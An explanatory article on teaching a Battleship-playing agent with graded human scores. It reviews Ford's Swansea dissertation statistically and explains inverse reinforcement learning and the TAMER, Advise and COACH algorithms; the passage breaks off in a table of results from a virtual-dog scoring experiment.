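# Teaching a game-playing agent with graded human rewards: interactive and inverse reinforcement learning, near misses, and unreliable scores

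## Reinforcement learning with a human teacher, and the two meanings of IRL

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, acts, receives a number that rates the action, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. Nobody shows it the correct move. In most applications a fixed rule in the software produces these numbers, but in interactive reinforcement learning a person produces some or all of them by watching the agent and scoring each action.

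The board game Battleship is a convenient example because it is simple enough to follow square by square but has too many possible boards to list. Ford (2023) had twenty people score the shots of an agent that had already learned the game from the software alone, for a master's dissertation at Swansea University titled *Investigating the Effect of Human-in-the-Loop Teaching on Model Performance*.

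### The game

Battleship is a two-player guessing game. Each player hides a fleet of ships on a grid, and the players take turns firing at single squares on each other's grids. After each shot, the player who fired learns whether it missed, hit or sank a ship. The first player to sink the other's whole fleet wins.

Ford's variant uses a 10×10 grid, and each side has ten ships: four of one square, three of two, two of three and one of four, covering 20 squares in total. Ships lie horizontally or vertically and do not move once play begins. At least one square of water separates any two ships. A hit does not earn a second turn.

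A random first shot therefore hits one time in five. Because ships can't touch, a player who sinks one also learns that the squares alongside it are water, so firing at them would waste a turn.

### States, actions and rewards

The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. For now, we can treat it as the grid as the player knows it, with every past hit, miss and sinking marked. An action is the choice of a square to fire at, so an unmarked grid offers 100 actions. Ford counts 200 because a shot at each square can hit or miss, but the agent chooses only the square, and the game determines the result. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing, which gives every square a probability in each state. An untrained policy might spread its shots evenly over the grid, while a good one puts most of the probability on the squares next to a fresh hit.

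The agent receives a reward after each action, and the reward function is the rule that assigns it. Ford's program gave 1.0 for a hit, −0.1 for a miss, −1.0 for an invalid shot such as a repeat, and 0.0 when the game ended in a loss. These are environment rewards, which the game's software fixes in advance. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given move to the end of the game, rather than just the next reward. If the last four shots of a game are a miss, a hit, a miss and a hit, the rewards are −0.1, 1.0, −0.1 and 1.0, and the return from the first of the four is 1.8. Some algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor such as 0.9 for every move of delay. With that factor, the return from the same four shots is about 1.45.

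An agent that fires alone until the fleet is sunk, never repeating a square, always collects 20 for its hits and loses 0.1 for each miss, so it earns more by finishing in fewer shots. Its total reward for the game is 18.0 if it needs 40 shots and 16.0 if it needs 60.

Two further quantities rate single choices. The action value, written Q, is the return the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and follows its policy afterwards. The state value, V, is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a survey, give the usual definition of the advantage as the difference between them:

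$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the policy, s the state and a the action. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behavior in the same state.

For example, suppose that in an endgame one two-square ship is left, the agent has hit it at D4, and only D3, D5 and J10 remain unshot. The other half of the ship is equally likely to be at D3 or D5, and J10 is too far away to be part of the ship. Suppose the policy still fires at J10 half the time and at D3 and D5 a quarter of the time each, but after a miss at D3 or D5 it always tries the other.

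| Shot | Probability under the policy | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.25 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| D5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| J10 | 0.50 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

A shot at D3 returns 1.0 if it hits and 0.9 if it misses, since the agent then hits at D5, so its average return is 0.95. A shot at J10 reduces the return by 0.1 and leaves the same problem, so its value is 0.85. The state value is 0.90. The gap between a sensible shot and a pointless one is small because the pointless shot only delays the hit. Discounting would widen the gap, as would an opponent who might win in the meantime.

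### What the player cannot see

The grid of past shots shows only part of the game's state, because the enemy's ships sit in fixed places that the player cannot see. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call a system partially observable when the agent's observations contain only part of the information about the underlying state. They illustrate this on a 5×5 Battleship board with three levels of visibility. At the lowest level, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, and has to remember where it has fired. At the middle level, it sees a grid of all its hits and misses. At the highest level, it also sees the ships.

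The middle level is how people normally play. The grid records every earlier observation, so the agent can choose its next shot from the grid alone, even though it still does not know where the ships are.

Ford also treats Battleship as partially observable, but for a slightly different reason: the player does not know before a shot whether it will hit. That uncertainty alone does not make a game partially observable, because the standard model of a fully visible task, the Markov decision process, specifies the probability of each next state, as Ford's own definition does. A dice game with every piece in plain view fits this model. Battleship is partially observable if the state includes the ships, because the player cannot see them.

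The player can have a belief, meaning a probability for every arrangement of ships that the shots so far have not ruled out. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) work this out in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* for a version on 8×8 boards in which one player may also ask yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees everything. The chance of a hit at a square is the total probability of the arrangements that have a ship there. In the endgame above, two arrangements remain, each with probability one half, so D3 and D5 each have a hit chance of 0.5 and J10 has none. Early in a game there are too many arrangements to list, so Grand and colleagues use a weighted sample. Always firing at the square with the highest hit chance is a strong strategy but, as they point out, not necessarily the best over a whole game.

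The game's rules determine how quickly a belief becomes more certain. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) describes a version in which the software reports hits but not sinkings, so the player has to infer from the pattern of hits that a ship has sunk. In Ford's version, both the players and the agent are told when a ship sinks.

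### How rewards change the policy

Ford's agent used a policy-gradient method. Its policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which turns the state into a probability for each possible shot. The agent plays with the current policy, records the rewards, and then shifts the parameters so that shots followed by high returns become more likely and shots followed by low returns less so. In symbols, the direction of the shift is

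$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{t'=t}^{T}R(s_{t'},a_{t'},s_{t'+1})\right]$$

On the left, J is the expected return of the policy with parameters θ, and ∇ gives the direction in which J rises fastest. On the right, the first factor is the change in the parameters that would make shot number t more likely. The second factor, the inner sum, weights that change by the reward-to-go, which is the total of the rewards R from that shot to the end of the game. The 𝔼 is an average over games played with the current policy, estimated in practice from a sample. In Ford's description, the agent estimates each update from a single sampled game.

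The inner sum starts at t rather than at the beginning of the game because a shot cannot affect what came before it. *Part 3* of OpenAI's online course on reinforcement learning presents this as common sense, and OpenAI's *Extra Material* gives the proof. The probabilities of all possible shots always add up to one, so raising some means lowering others, and the first factor averages to zero over the shots that the policy might choose. An earlier reward is already fixed when the agent chooses, so its product with that factor also averages to zero, but it adds noise in any finite sample.

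Even the trimmed formula credits individual shots poorly over a single game. The four closing shots described earlier (miss, hit, miss, hit) have rewards-to-go of 1.8, 1.9, 0.9 and 1.0. Every weight is positive, so the update pushes towards repeating both misses, and it pushes harder for the first miss than for the final hit. These chance effects cancel out only over many games.

A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the state value, from each reward-to-go. OpenAI explains that this leaves the average update unchanged but makes the samples vary less. On average, the weight on each shot becomes its advantage. In the endgame, the pointless shot at J10 has an average weight of +0.85 without a baseline and −0.05 with one. The formula in Ford's dissertation has no baseline.

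### A person in the loop

Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person to the exchange between agent and game. In the cycle Ford describes, the agent makes its move, the game updates the board and shows the result to both the agent and the person, and the person gives feedback before the cycle starts again. The feedback in Ford's study was a number from −1.0 to +1.0 with one decimal place. This allows 21 different scores, so the feedback is graded, unlike a two-valued score that can only mark a shot good or bad.

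The teacher does not have to play the game. Zhang and colleagues compare the teacher to a sports coach, who often cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. Giving feedback is also easier for the teacher than writing a reward function, which requires deciding in advance what every kind of move is worth.

Unlike an environment reward, a human score can rate either the result of a shot or the choice that led to it. The person sees the result before typing a number, and it is not obvious which of the two the number should rate. Ford's account allows either, since it describes feedback in general as often measuring how good the result was, but the participants were to judge how the agent was performing. In the endgame, for example, a shot at D3 is as good as any available but misses half the time. The software always gives −0.1 for a miss, whereas a teacher might give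 +0.8 if judging the choice or −0.5 if judging the result.

The teacher may also know more than the agent. In Battleship, a near miss is a shot that lands one square from a ship, and only someone who knows where the ship is can recognise every near miss. If such a teacher scores near misses higher than other misses, the scores give the agent information about the ships' locations that the game does not.

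### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown reward function from someone's behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem and some early solutions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The method is appealing for tasks such as driving, the example in The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans*. Few people could write down exactly how much worse it is to endanger a pedestrian than to run a stop sign, but many can drive, and records of their driving contain the answer in some form. For much the same reason, LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, presents the technique as a possible way to align AI systems with human values.

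Zhang and colleagues describe most of the algorithms as working in rounds. The learner starts by acting on a random policy. It compares its behaviour with the expert's and estimates a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores highest. Then it trains a new policy on that reward function by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeats the process until its behaviour is close enough to the expert's. This takes a lot of computation because every round contains a complete reinforcement learning problem. For Battleship, the data would be records of a strong player's games, and the reward function would have to explain, among other things, the player's habit of avoiding the squares around sunk ships.

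Ng and Russell saw that a large set of reward functions usually fits the same behaviour, a difficulty they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Battleship gives a less extreme example. An agent that plays alone, never repeats a shot and fires until it has sunk the fleet always makes 20 hits, so only the number of misses varies. A reward function that gives 1 for a hit and −0.1 for a miss therefore leads to the same best play as one that gives 0 for a hit and −3 for a miss, and more data would not distinguish the two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the problem back to Russell in 1998 and note that it remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

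This hardly matters to somebody who only wants to copy the player. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Ng that, under certain assumptions, a learner can match an expert's policy without identifying the expert's reward function. But it matters as soon as the rules change. If the agent can stop at any time, the first of the two Battleship reward functions makes it play, while the second makes it quit before firing a shot, because each miss scores −3 and each hit scores 0.

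Ford's study uses IRL for interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person judges what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm works out what a person is trying to achieve. A search for "IRL" turns up both.

Interactive and inverse reinforcement learning combine when a learner treats scores as evidence about a reward function that the teacher has in mind but has not written down. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central insight of work on human feedback is that such feedback is not simply another environment reward. If a teacher gives −0.6 for shots into open water, −0.1 for near misses and +0.9 for hits, a learner can add up those numbers as they stand, or it can infer a rule that would produce them and apply that rule to shots the teacher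 never saw. Inferring the rule while still playing and receiving responses is called interactive inverse reinforcement learning. One advantage of using scores as evidence is that they cover the agent's bad moves as well as its good ones, while a strong player's games contain few bad moves to learn from.

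## The Battleship study

Ford wanted to know whether human feedback still helps when an agent has many possible moves. Much of the earlier research used small tasks, some with only four possible actions at a time, while an unmarked Battleship grid offers 100. Ford planned to compare how well the agent played against humans before and after people scored its shots.

### Twenty teachers, one game each

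Ford built the game with OpenAI Gym, a free toolkit for making and testing reinforcement learning agents. The program placed both fleets at random before every game. Ford says the agent first went through millions of training runs, until its performance seemed optimal.

Each of the twenty participants then played five games against this untaught agent, scored every shot while watching it play one complete game without an opponent, and finally played five games against the taught version. That gave 100 games against each version and roughly 2,000 scores, an average of about 95 per participant.

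During the teaching game, a black spot marked the agent's latest shot and the participant typed a score into a text box. Ford limited scores to between −1.0 and +1.0 to match the lowest and highest environment rewards, but did not tell participants what rewards the software gave for a hit or a miss, so that they would not copy them. They knew only that good actions should get positive scores and bad actions negative ones, and that they could use the whole range.

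It is unclear whether all the participants taught the agent before anyone played the new version. Ford says so in the introduction, but the chapter on limitations describes each participant playing both versions in one sitting. That would mean that the first person played an agent taught for one game and the last person an agent taught for twenty. In that case, the results for "the taught agent" are an average over twenty different agents.

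Ford says the taught agent learned from both the scores and the environment rewards, but also does not say how the two were combined. The agent most likely learned from the software first and from people afterwards.

Either way, the teaching was brief. In OpenAI's published example code for this kind of algorithm, the agent updates its policy once after each batch of games. Ford describes one update per game, so twenty teaching games would mean about twenty updates. The agent had already completed millions of training runs without a teacher.

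### The near-miss suggestion

In describing the reward system, Ford gives the example that a wider range of scores allows a person to score near misses slightly higher than other misses. Ford does not indicate that the instructions to participants included this example, and does not report what scores they gave to near misses.

Participants would have needed to see the ships to follow the suggestion, and they probably could, although the dissertation never says so outright. In an ordinary match, the right-hand grid shows the human player's own fleet in green, along with the agent's shots at it. Ford says the display changed during teaching to include the text box and mentions no other change, so the agent was presumably firing at ships the participant could see. If the ships were hidden, a participant could have recognised many near misses only several shots later, after the agent had found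 the ship.

Near misses are also more common on this board than the name suggests. Of the 80 squares of water, up to 60 could share a side with one of the ten ships. The number is lower when ships lie along the edge of the board or share neighbouring squares, but a large part of the water is still next to a ship.

Taken literally, the definition also counts a shot beside a sunken ship as a near miss, because it lands one square from a ship. Such a shot is always wasted, so a teacher who gave a bonus to every shot next to a ship would encourage a mistake that good players avoid. The bonus makes sense only for shots next to ships that are still afloat.

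### Wins

Ford reports these results for the 100 games against each version:

| | Untaught agent | Taught agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps in a game | 46 | 47 |
| Most steps in a game | 70 | 65 |
| Mean steps per game | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| Wins per loss | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The abstract, also on Ford's project page, concludes that the taught agent outperforms the untaught one. In the discussion, Ford says that the taught agent won 18% more games. That figure is too high because it comes from dividing 1.3 by 1.1, which are ratios of wins to losses, not numbers of wins. A ratio of 1.1 means winning 52.4% of games, and a ratio of 1.3 means winning 56.5%. Over 100 games, the rounded ratios fit 52 or 53 wins before teaching and 56 or 57 after it, so the taught agent won three to five more games, an increase of 6% to 10%.

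A difference this small could easily be luck. Ford does not report a significance test, but the ratios allow a simple one. The win rates differ by about 4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical chance variation in such a difference) of about 7 points. The difference is therefore about 0.6 standard errors (z ≈ 0.6), below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Two equally good agents would differ by at least this much in more than half of such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of teaching runs from about 10 points worse to 18 points better.

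How many games would it take to detect a real difference of this size? *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives a standard approximation for comparing two proportions:

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here n is the number of games for each agent, p₁ and p₂ are the two true win rates, and p̄ is their average. The first z is 1.960 if we accept a 5% risk of finding a difference between equal agents, and the second is 0.842 if we accept a 20% risk of missing a real difference. Win rates of 0.524 and 0.565 give about 2,300 games per agent, or 460 people each playing five games against each version.

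The number of games needed is sensitive to how the ratios were rounded. It would be about 1,600 if the true rates were 52% and 57%, and about 4,300 if they were 53% and 56%, both far more than 100.

The calculation also treats each game as independent, although five games by the same person are likely to resemble each other. Ford notes that the participants probably differed in skill and that luck decides some games of Battleship.

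### Shorter games

The mean number of steps fell by 2.8, or about 5% (Ford gives 4%), and this fall is harder to attribute to chance. Ford does not report how much the games varied in length, but the shortest and longest games limit how large that variation could be. Even if every game had ended at one of those two extremes, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 steps, and the difference would be 1.9 standard errors from zero, just under the usual threshold for statistical significance. The real games must have varied less. With half the variation, the difference would be nearly four standard errors from zero. So games against the taught agent probably do tend to be shorter, again assuming that the games were independent.

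But shorter games do not necessarily mean a better agent, because either player can end a match by winning it. Ford found no clear relation between length and result. The taught agent won one game in 51 moves and lost another to the human in 47.

Everyone played the untaught agent first. Before playing the taught one, they had played five games and watched another full game, so they may have improved at Battleship. *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, a guide to planning experiments with people, calls this a learning effect, in which participants may do better in the second condition because they practised in the first. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants take the conditions in the opposite order.

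Ford raises the opposite concern, that participants may have been tired or bored by their last five games and the agent may have won more because they played worse. That could explain the extra wins but not the shorter games, because a tired player needs more shots to sink the fleet, which makes games longer if the agent is unchanged. Practice would have the reverse effect, making games shorter but giving the agent fewer wins.

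The table shows shorter games and more wins, both of which a better agent would produce. Both changes would have to be reliable to be good evidence for the teaching, and the win rate is so uncertain that the true effect on it could be zero or negative. In that case, practice alone would explain the results.

As a simple check, Ford could have had some participants play the untaught agent again in the second round, without telling them. Any change in their results would have come from practice or tiredness. Ford could have added this check without changing the order of the study.

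### The play that people scored

The teaching games were much longer than the matches, which raises doubts about what the participants were scoring. The teaching games had about 95 scores each, close to the average of about 96 shots that an agent firing at random, without repeating a square, needs to hit 20 squares out of 100.

Simulations by DataGenetics, a website that analyzes classic games, show how much better a simple strategy can do. They use a 17-square fleet whose ships may touch, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Random firing took a median of 97 shots to sink the fleet. A program that searched around each hit took 64, and one that always fired where a ship was most likely to be took 42.

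Some of the difference between teaching games and matches is expected, because a game without an opponent continues until the agent has found everything. But no match against the untaught agent lasted more than 70 steps, and the agent won about half of them. An agent that normally needs 95 shots would hardly ever win within 70.

In Ford's example of the environment rewards from one stretch of training, about 77% were below zero, so at most 23% were for hits. At that rate, the agent would need at least 86 shots to hit 20 squares. It seems to have played worse in training than in matches.

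One possible reason is that the agent chose its shots differently in training and in the match. In OpenAI's example code, the agent draws each training action at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it sometimes tries unlikely ones. If the match program always took the most probable square, the same policy would have played more strongly in the match. Ford does not say how the agent chose in either setting. Repeated shots could also have lengthened the teaching games. In either case, the participants may have spent much of their effort on mistakes that the agent would not have made in a match.

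### Wasted shots

Ford's best evidence that the teaching had an effect is that the taught agent never fired beside sunken ships in its 100 games, a total of more than 5,000 shots. The untaught agent did so multiple times. Practice or tiredness in the human players cannot explain this difference, because the agent chose its own shots.

Ford's explanation, which is plausible, is that participants knew the rules and probably gave these shots negative scores. The software gives −0.1 for a shot beside a sunken ship, the same as for a sensible shot that misses, while a person can give −1.0 to the first and 0.0 to the second. The agent would then learn from a single game that the first shot is worse, which it could learn from environment rewards only by averaging over many games.

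However, Ford does not report how often the untaught agent made the mistake, so the size of the change is unknown. If the mistake happened only a few times in 100 games, its absence from the next 100 is weaker evidence of a change. The scores for these shots are also missing, and about twenty updates would not normally be enough to remove a habit completely. Teaching a second copy of the agent with new participants would show whether the scores caused the change or it was an accident of one training run.

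Even if the scores did remove the habit, they did not have to be graded. A person with only two buttons could have marked a shot beside a sunken ship as bad and a reasonable miss as good. The improvement would have come from the person's knowledge of the rules, which a two-valued score can express.

### Positive scores for failed shots

Ford compares one participant's scores with the environment rewards over a single round of training (an epoch). Of the participant's scores, 15.05% were below zero, compared with 76.86% of the environment rewards. Ford sees the lower share of negative scores as the kind of positive reinforcement people use when they teach each other.

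The percentages differ partly because the software gives every ordinary miss −0.1, which is only just below zero but still counts as negative. The mean rewards are much closer, at 0.17 for the person and 0.14 for the software. The software gave large rewards to a few shots, while the person gave smaller rewards to many.

By a rough estimate, this person gave at least 59 failed shots a score of zero or higher. The figure of 15.05% fits 14 negative scores out of 93, and 93 shots is about the length of one teaching game. At most 20 of those shots can have been hits, so at least 73 failed, and at most 14 of the failures can have received negative scores.

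Some of these may have been near misses, and others may have been reasonable guesses or shots by an agent that the participant wanted to encourage. The percentages do not distinguish between these reasons. The learner may be affected in any case, since an agent that collects positive scores for misses can gain by prolonging the game. Ford says there were too few examples to tell whether the positive tendency affected performance.

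### The comparison that was missing

In the conclusion, Ford suggests that the wider range of values allowed the training to "expand the state-action space", and that this improved the agent's strategy. The rules of the game fix that space, so Ford presumably means that the agent learned to act well in more situations. The study cannot show that the range of values caused any improvement, because every participant used the same scale. Nobody taught a copy of the agent with two-valued scores, so the study did not test whether scoring near misses helps.

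The study also did not include a copy of the agent trained for twenty more games on environment rewards. Updates from single games are erratic, so even after millions of training runs, an agent can play slightly better or worse after any short stretch of further training. Without such a copy, we cannot tell how much of a change came from having a human teacher and how much from further training of any sort.

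Ford acknowledges much of this in the limitations chapter, writing that it is difficult to conclude whether the teaching had much effect when there were millions of training runs and twenty teaching games. Ford also mentions the small number of participants, the repetitive task and the project's short timeframe. This account describes the evidence more accurately than the claim in the abstract, and it is reasonable for a master's project that Ford intended as groundwork for later studies.

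A follow-up would need people only to teach the agent. For testing, each copy of the agent could clear thousands of random boards by itself, and the researcher could count the shots. The results would then not depend on a human opponent's skill, practice or tiredness. DataGenetics ran 100 million boards for each of its strategies.

A program could be the opponent if the researcher wanted matches. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tests several methods of improving a Battleship strategy against two such programs. One fires at random. The other searches in a checkerboard pattern suited to the smallest ship and, once it finds a ship, tries to sink it as quickly as possible. The paper reports results with 95% confidence intervals. Three of the methods significantly improve on the starting strategy, but the differences between those three are inconclusive.

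To isolate the effect of the near-miss scores, the researcher could teach several copies of the same agent with participants' original scores, and several others with the same scores except that each near miss is lowered to what that participant gave ordinary misses. If the first group then needed fewer shots to clear a board, the extra credit for near misses would be the likely reason.

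## What a human score can mean to the learner

Ford does not explain how the agent used its teachers' scores. A learner can treat a score as a reward to collect, a judgement to predict, evidence that the move was right, or an estimate of the move's advantage. The same score can change the agent's behaviour in different ways depending on which interpretation the designer chooses.

A single shot is enough to compare them. In the endgame from earlier, the agent has a hit at D4 and only D3, D5 and J10 left to shoot. Suppose the rest of the ship is at D5 and the agent fires at D3. The software gives −0.1 for the miss. A teacher who can see the ship gives +0.2 for a near miss, because D3 is next to the ship. The agent then hits at D5, which earns +1.0 from the software and +0.9 from the teacher.

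### The score as a reward

The simplest option is to add the score to the environment reward:

$$r'_t=r_t+\beta h_t$$

Here r is the environment reward, h is the human score and β is a weight the designer chooses. Without r, the score replaces the environment reward. The agent then maximises the return as usual. Ford's formula sums rewards, so the Battleship agent probably used its scores in one of these two ways.

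With β = 1, the shot at D3 is worth −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 and the hit at D5 is worth 1.9, so the reward-to-go from D3 is 2.0. If the scores replaced the environment rewards, the reward-to-go would be 1.1. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes early work in which adding human rewards to the environment rewards made the agent learn faster.

This treatment suits a teacher who scores each move by a fixed rule and leaves later moves to later scores. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) notes that scoring only the immediate result is convenient because the teacher doesn't have to think ahead, but cites behavioural evidence that people don't typically score this way. If our teacher gave D3 +0.2 because the miss reveals where the ship is, the score already includes some credit for the coming hit,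 and the agent counts that hit again when it adds up the rewards.

Adding the teacher's scores to the software's can also change which play is best. If the agent knew that the ship was at D5, it should fire there at once, because that would earn 1.0 from the software, while firing at D3 first would earn 0.9 in total. With the teacher's scores added, firing at D3 first is worth 2.0, more than the 1.9 for firing straight at D5.

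There is a known way to add rewards without this side effect. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recounts, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best policies stay the same if the extra reward has the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is a fixed number for each state. Over a whole game the terms cancel, so every way of playing from the same start collects the same extra amount, provided that the potential is zero when the game ends. Our teacher's scores do not meet this condition, because they total 1.1 for the detour and 0.9 for the direct hit. People who type scores by hand have no reason to make the totals match.

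Designers have often limited the problem by making the agent discount future rewards heavily. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) lists six earlier projects, five of which used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9. Factors below 0.9 are rare when a program supplies the rewards. With a factor of 0.7, a score five moves ahead counts for 17% of its value. The sixth project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 13% of its value.

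### TAMER: predicting the teacher's score

Knox and Stone took this short-sightedness to its limit in TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which they introduced in 2008. Its discount factor is 0. The agent learns to predict what score the teacher would give each possible move, and picks the move with the highest prediction:

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\bigl(h-\hat H(s,a)\bigr)\,\phi(s,a),\qquad a=\arg\max_{a'}\hat H(s,a')$$

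Ĥ is the predicted score, and φ is a list of features of the move, such as whether the square touches a fresh hit. The weights w determine how much each feature adds to the prediction, and α sets the size of the correction. This update is for a linear model, but any method of fitting numbers to examples would work. In tasks where the agent does not wait for the teacher, TAMER also spreads each score over several recent moves because people take time to react.

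The agent can ignore future scores only if the teacher already considers each action's later effects when scoring it. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) states this assumption and adds that TAMER has no planning mechanism or methodical exploration. If a miss at D3 is useful because it reveals the ship's position, the teacher has to include that in the score for D3.

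A positive score can lower the model's prediction for a move. Suppose the model predicted +0.5 for the shot at D3, and the human scored it +0.2. A correction that closes half the gap lowers the prediction to +0.35. If D5, which also touches the hit at D4, has the same features, its prediction falls to +0.35 too. The agent would still choose either square over J10, as long as its prediction for J10 is lower.

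MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, constructed a case in which rewarding a wheeled robot for a correct action made it stop doing it. They first taught a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large score. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying still below the predicted reward for driving forward.

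In a simulation by Shah and colleagues on a 10×10 grid, TAMER also did badly with teachers who scored only immediate results, because it pursued the nearest reward and did not plan beyond it. This would matter less in Battleship, where a teacher who gave 1.0 for hits and −0.1 for misses would lead TAMER to fire wherever a hit was most likely, which is a strong strategy.

A later version, Deep TAMER, replaced the simple model with a neural network. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that an agent trained this way performed better than its human trainers. That survey describes the teacher's score as negative, neutral or positive, but Knox and Stone allow the score to be any real number, so TAMER can use all 21 values on Ford's scale.

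### Advise: evidence that a move is right

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues object to turning feedback into a reward, because it is unclear how many points a comment like "that's right" is worth. Their algorithm, Advise, treats the comment as evidence about which move is best. It accepts only two labels, right and wrong, so a graded score has to go through a cut-off first. With a cut-off at zero, our +0.2 becomes "right".

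The teacher sometimes makes mistakes, or the label gets garbled on its way to the agent. Advise represents this with a number C, the consistency, which is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for a move minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the move is right is

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

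For C = 0.8 and three net approvals, the probability is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98.5%. Each approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so three approvals turn even odds into 64 to 1. Ten approvals and seven objections give the same result as three approvals and no objections. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and the probability stays at 50%.

The formula applies to a single move. When choosing between moves, Advise also assumes that the teacher has exactly one best move in mind, so approval of one counts against the others. It then multiplies the resulting probabilities by the agent's own estimate of how likely each move is to be best, and rescales the products to add up to one.

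If we take the policy's probabilities in our endgame as those estimates, a single "right" label for D3 gives

| Shot | Agent alone | From the label | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 25% | 67% | 57% |
| D5 | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| J10 | 50% | 17% | 29% |

Approving D3 makes D5 less likely, although the agent has no reason to prefer either. The assumption that there is a single best move fails here, as it often would in Battleship, where many squares can be equally good. Griffith and colleagues had the same problem in their experiments, so when several moves were equally good, they took 10 points off the environment reward for all but one.

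Those experiments used small versions of two arcade games, Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program as the teacher. The researchers compared Advise with three ways of using labels as rewards or values, and measured how much each improved on an agent without a teacher over 300 games. With a perfect teacher that commented on every move, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and the next best method gained 0.58. In Frogger, the gains were 0.45 and 0.16. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise still gained the most, with 0.21 against 0.16 in Pac-Man and 0.16 against 0.04 in Frogger.

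Advise did not always perform best. In Pac-Man, when the teacher commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise gained 0.13 while another method gained 0.25. The comparison also favored Advise somewhat, because it used the teacher's true consistency, while the researchers tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher and did not retune them for worse ones. Every label was either right or wrong, so these results do not show whether a graded score would have helped.

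Advise would need changes before it could learn Battleship. It counts labels separately for each state, and after the first few shots the same grid of hits and misses hardly ever comes up twice. Most moves would have at most one label, so a teacher could rarely give a move three net approvals.

### COACH: how much better than usual

In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), MacGlashan and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of the move's advantage. The basic update is

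$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,h\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how good they are. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes COACH as replacing the critic with a human. COACH uses the policy gradient from earlier, with the human score in place of the reward-to-go.

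The sign of the score determines whether the move becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. In our endgame, the +0.2 for D3 raises D3's probability a little, and the later hit at D5 does not affect that update. The basic version does not add up later scores because it treats each score as an advantage, which already accounts for what follows the move.

The advantage of D3 in our earlier calculation was +0.05, so the teacher's score is four times too high. That would be harmless if every score were four times too high, since the agent would just learn faster. Hidden ships cause a more serious problem, because the +0.05 is an average over both places where the ship could be. For a teacher who can see that the ship is at D5, the shot at D3 has an advantage of exactly 0.

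COACH depends on people scoring a move by comparing it with what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They scored each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The researchers told them beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed them what that looked like. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest safe path.

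The researchers had programmed every step the dogs took, so the dogs were not learning. Each dog behaved according to its label for two rounds, then all of them took the detour in the third. The researchers then compared the scores for the first step of the third round, which was the same step from the same square for every participant.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
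| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

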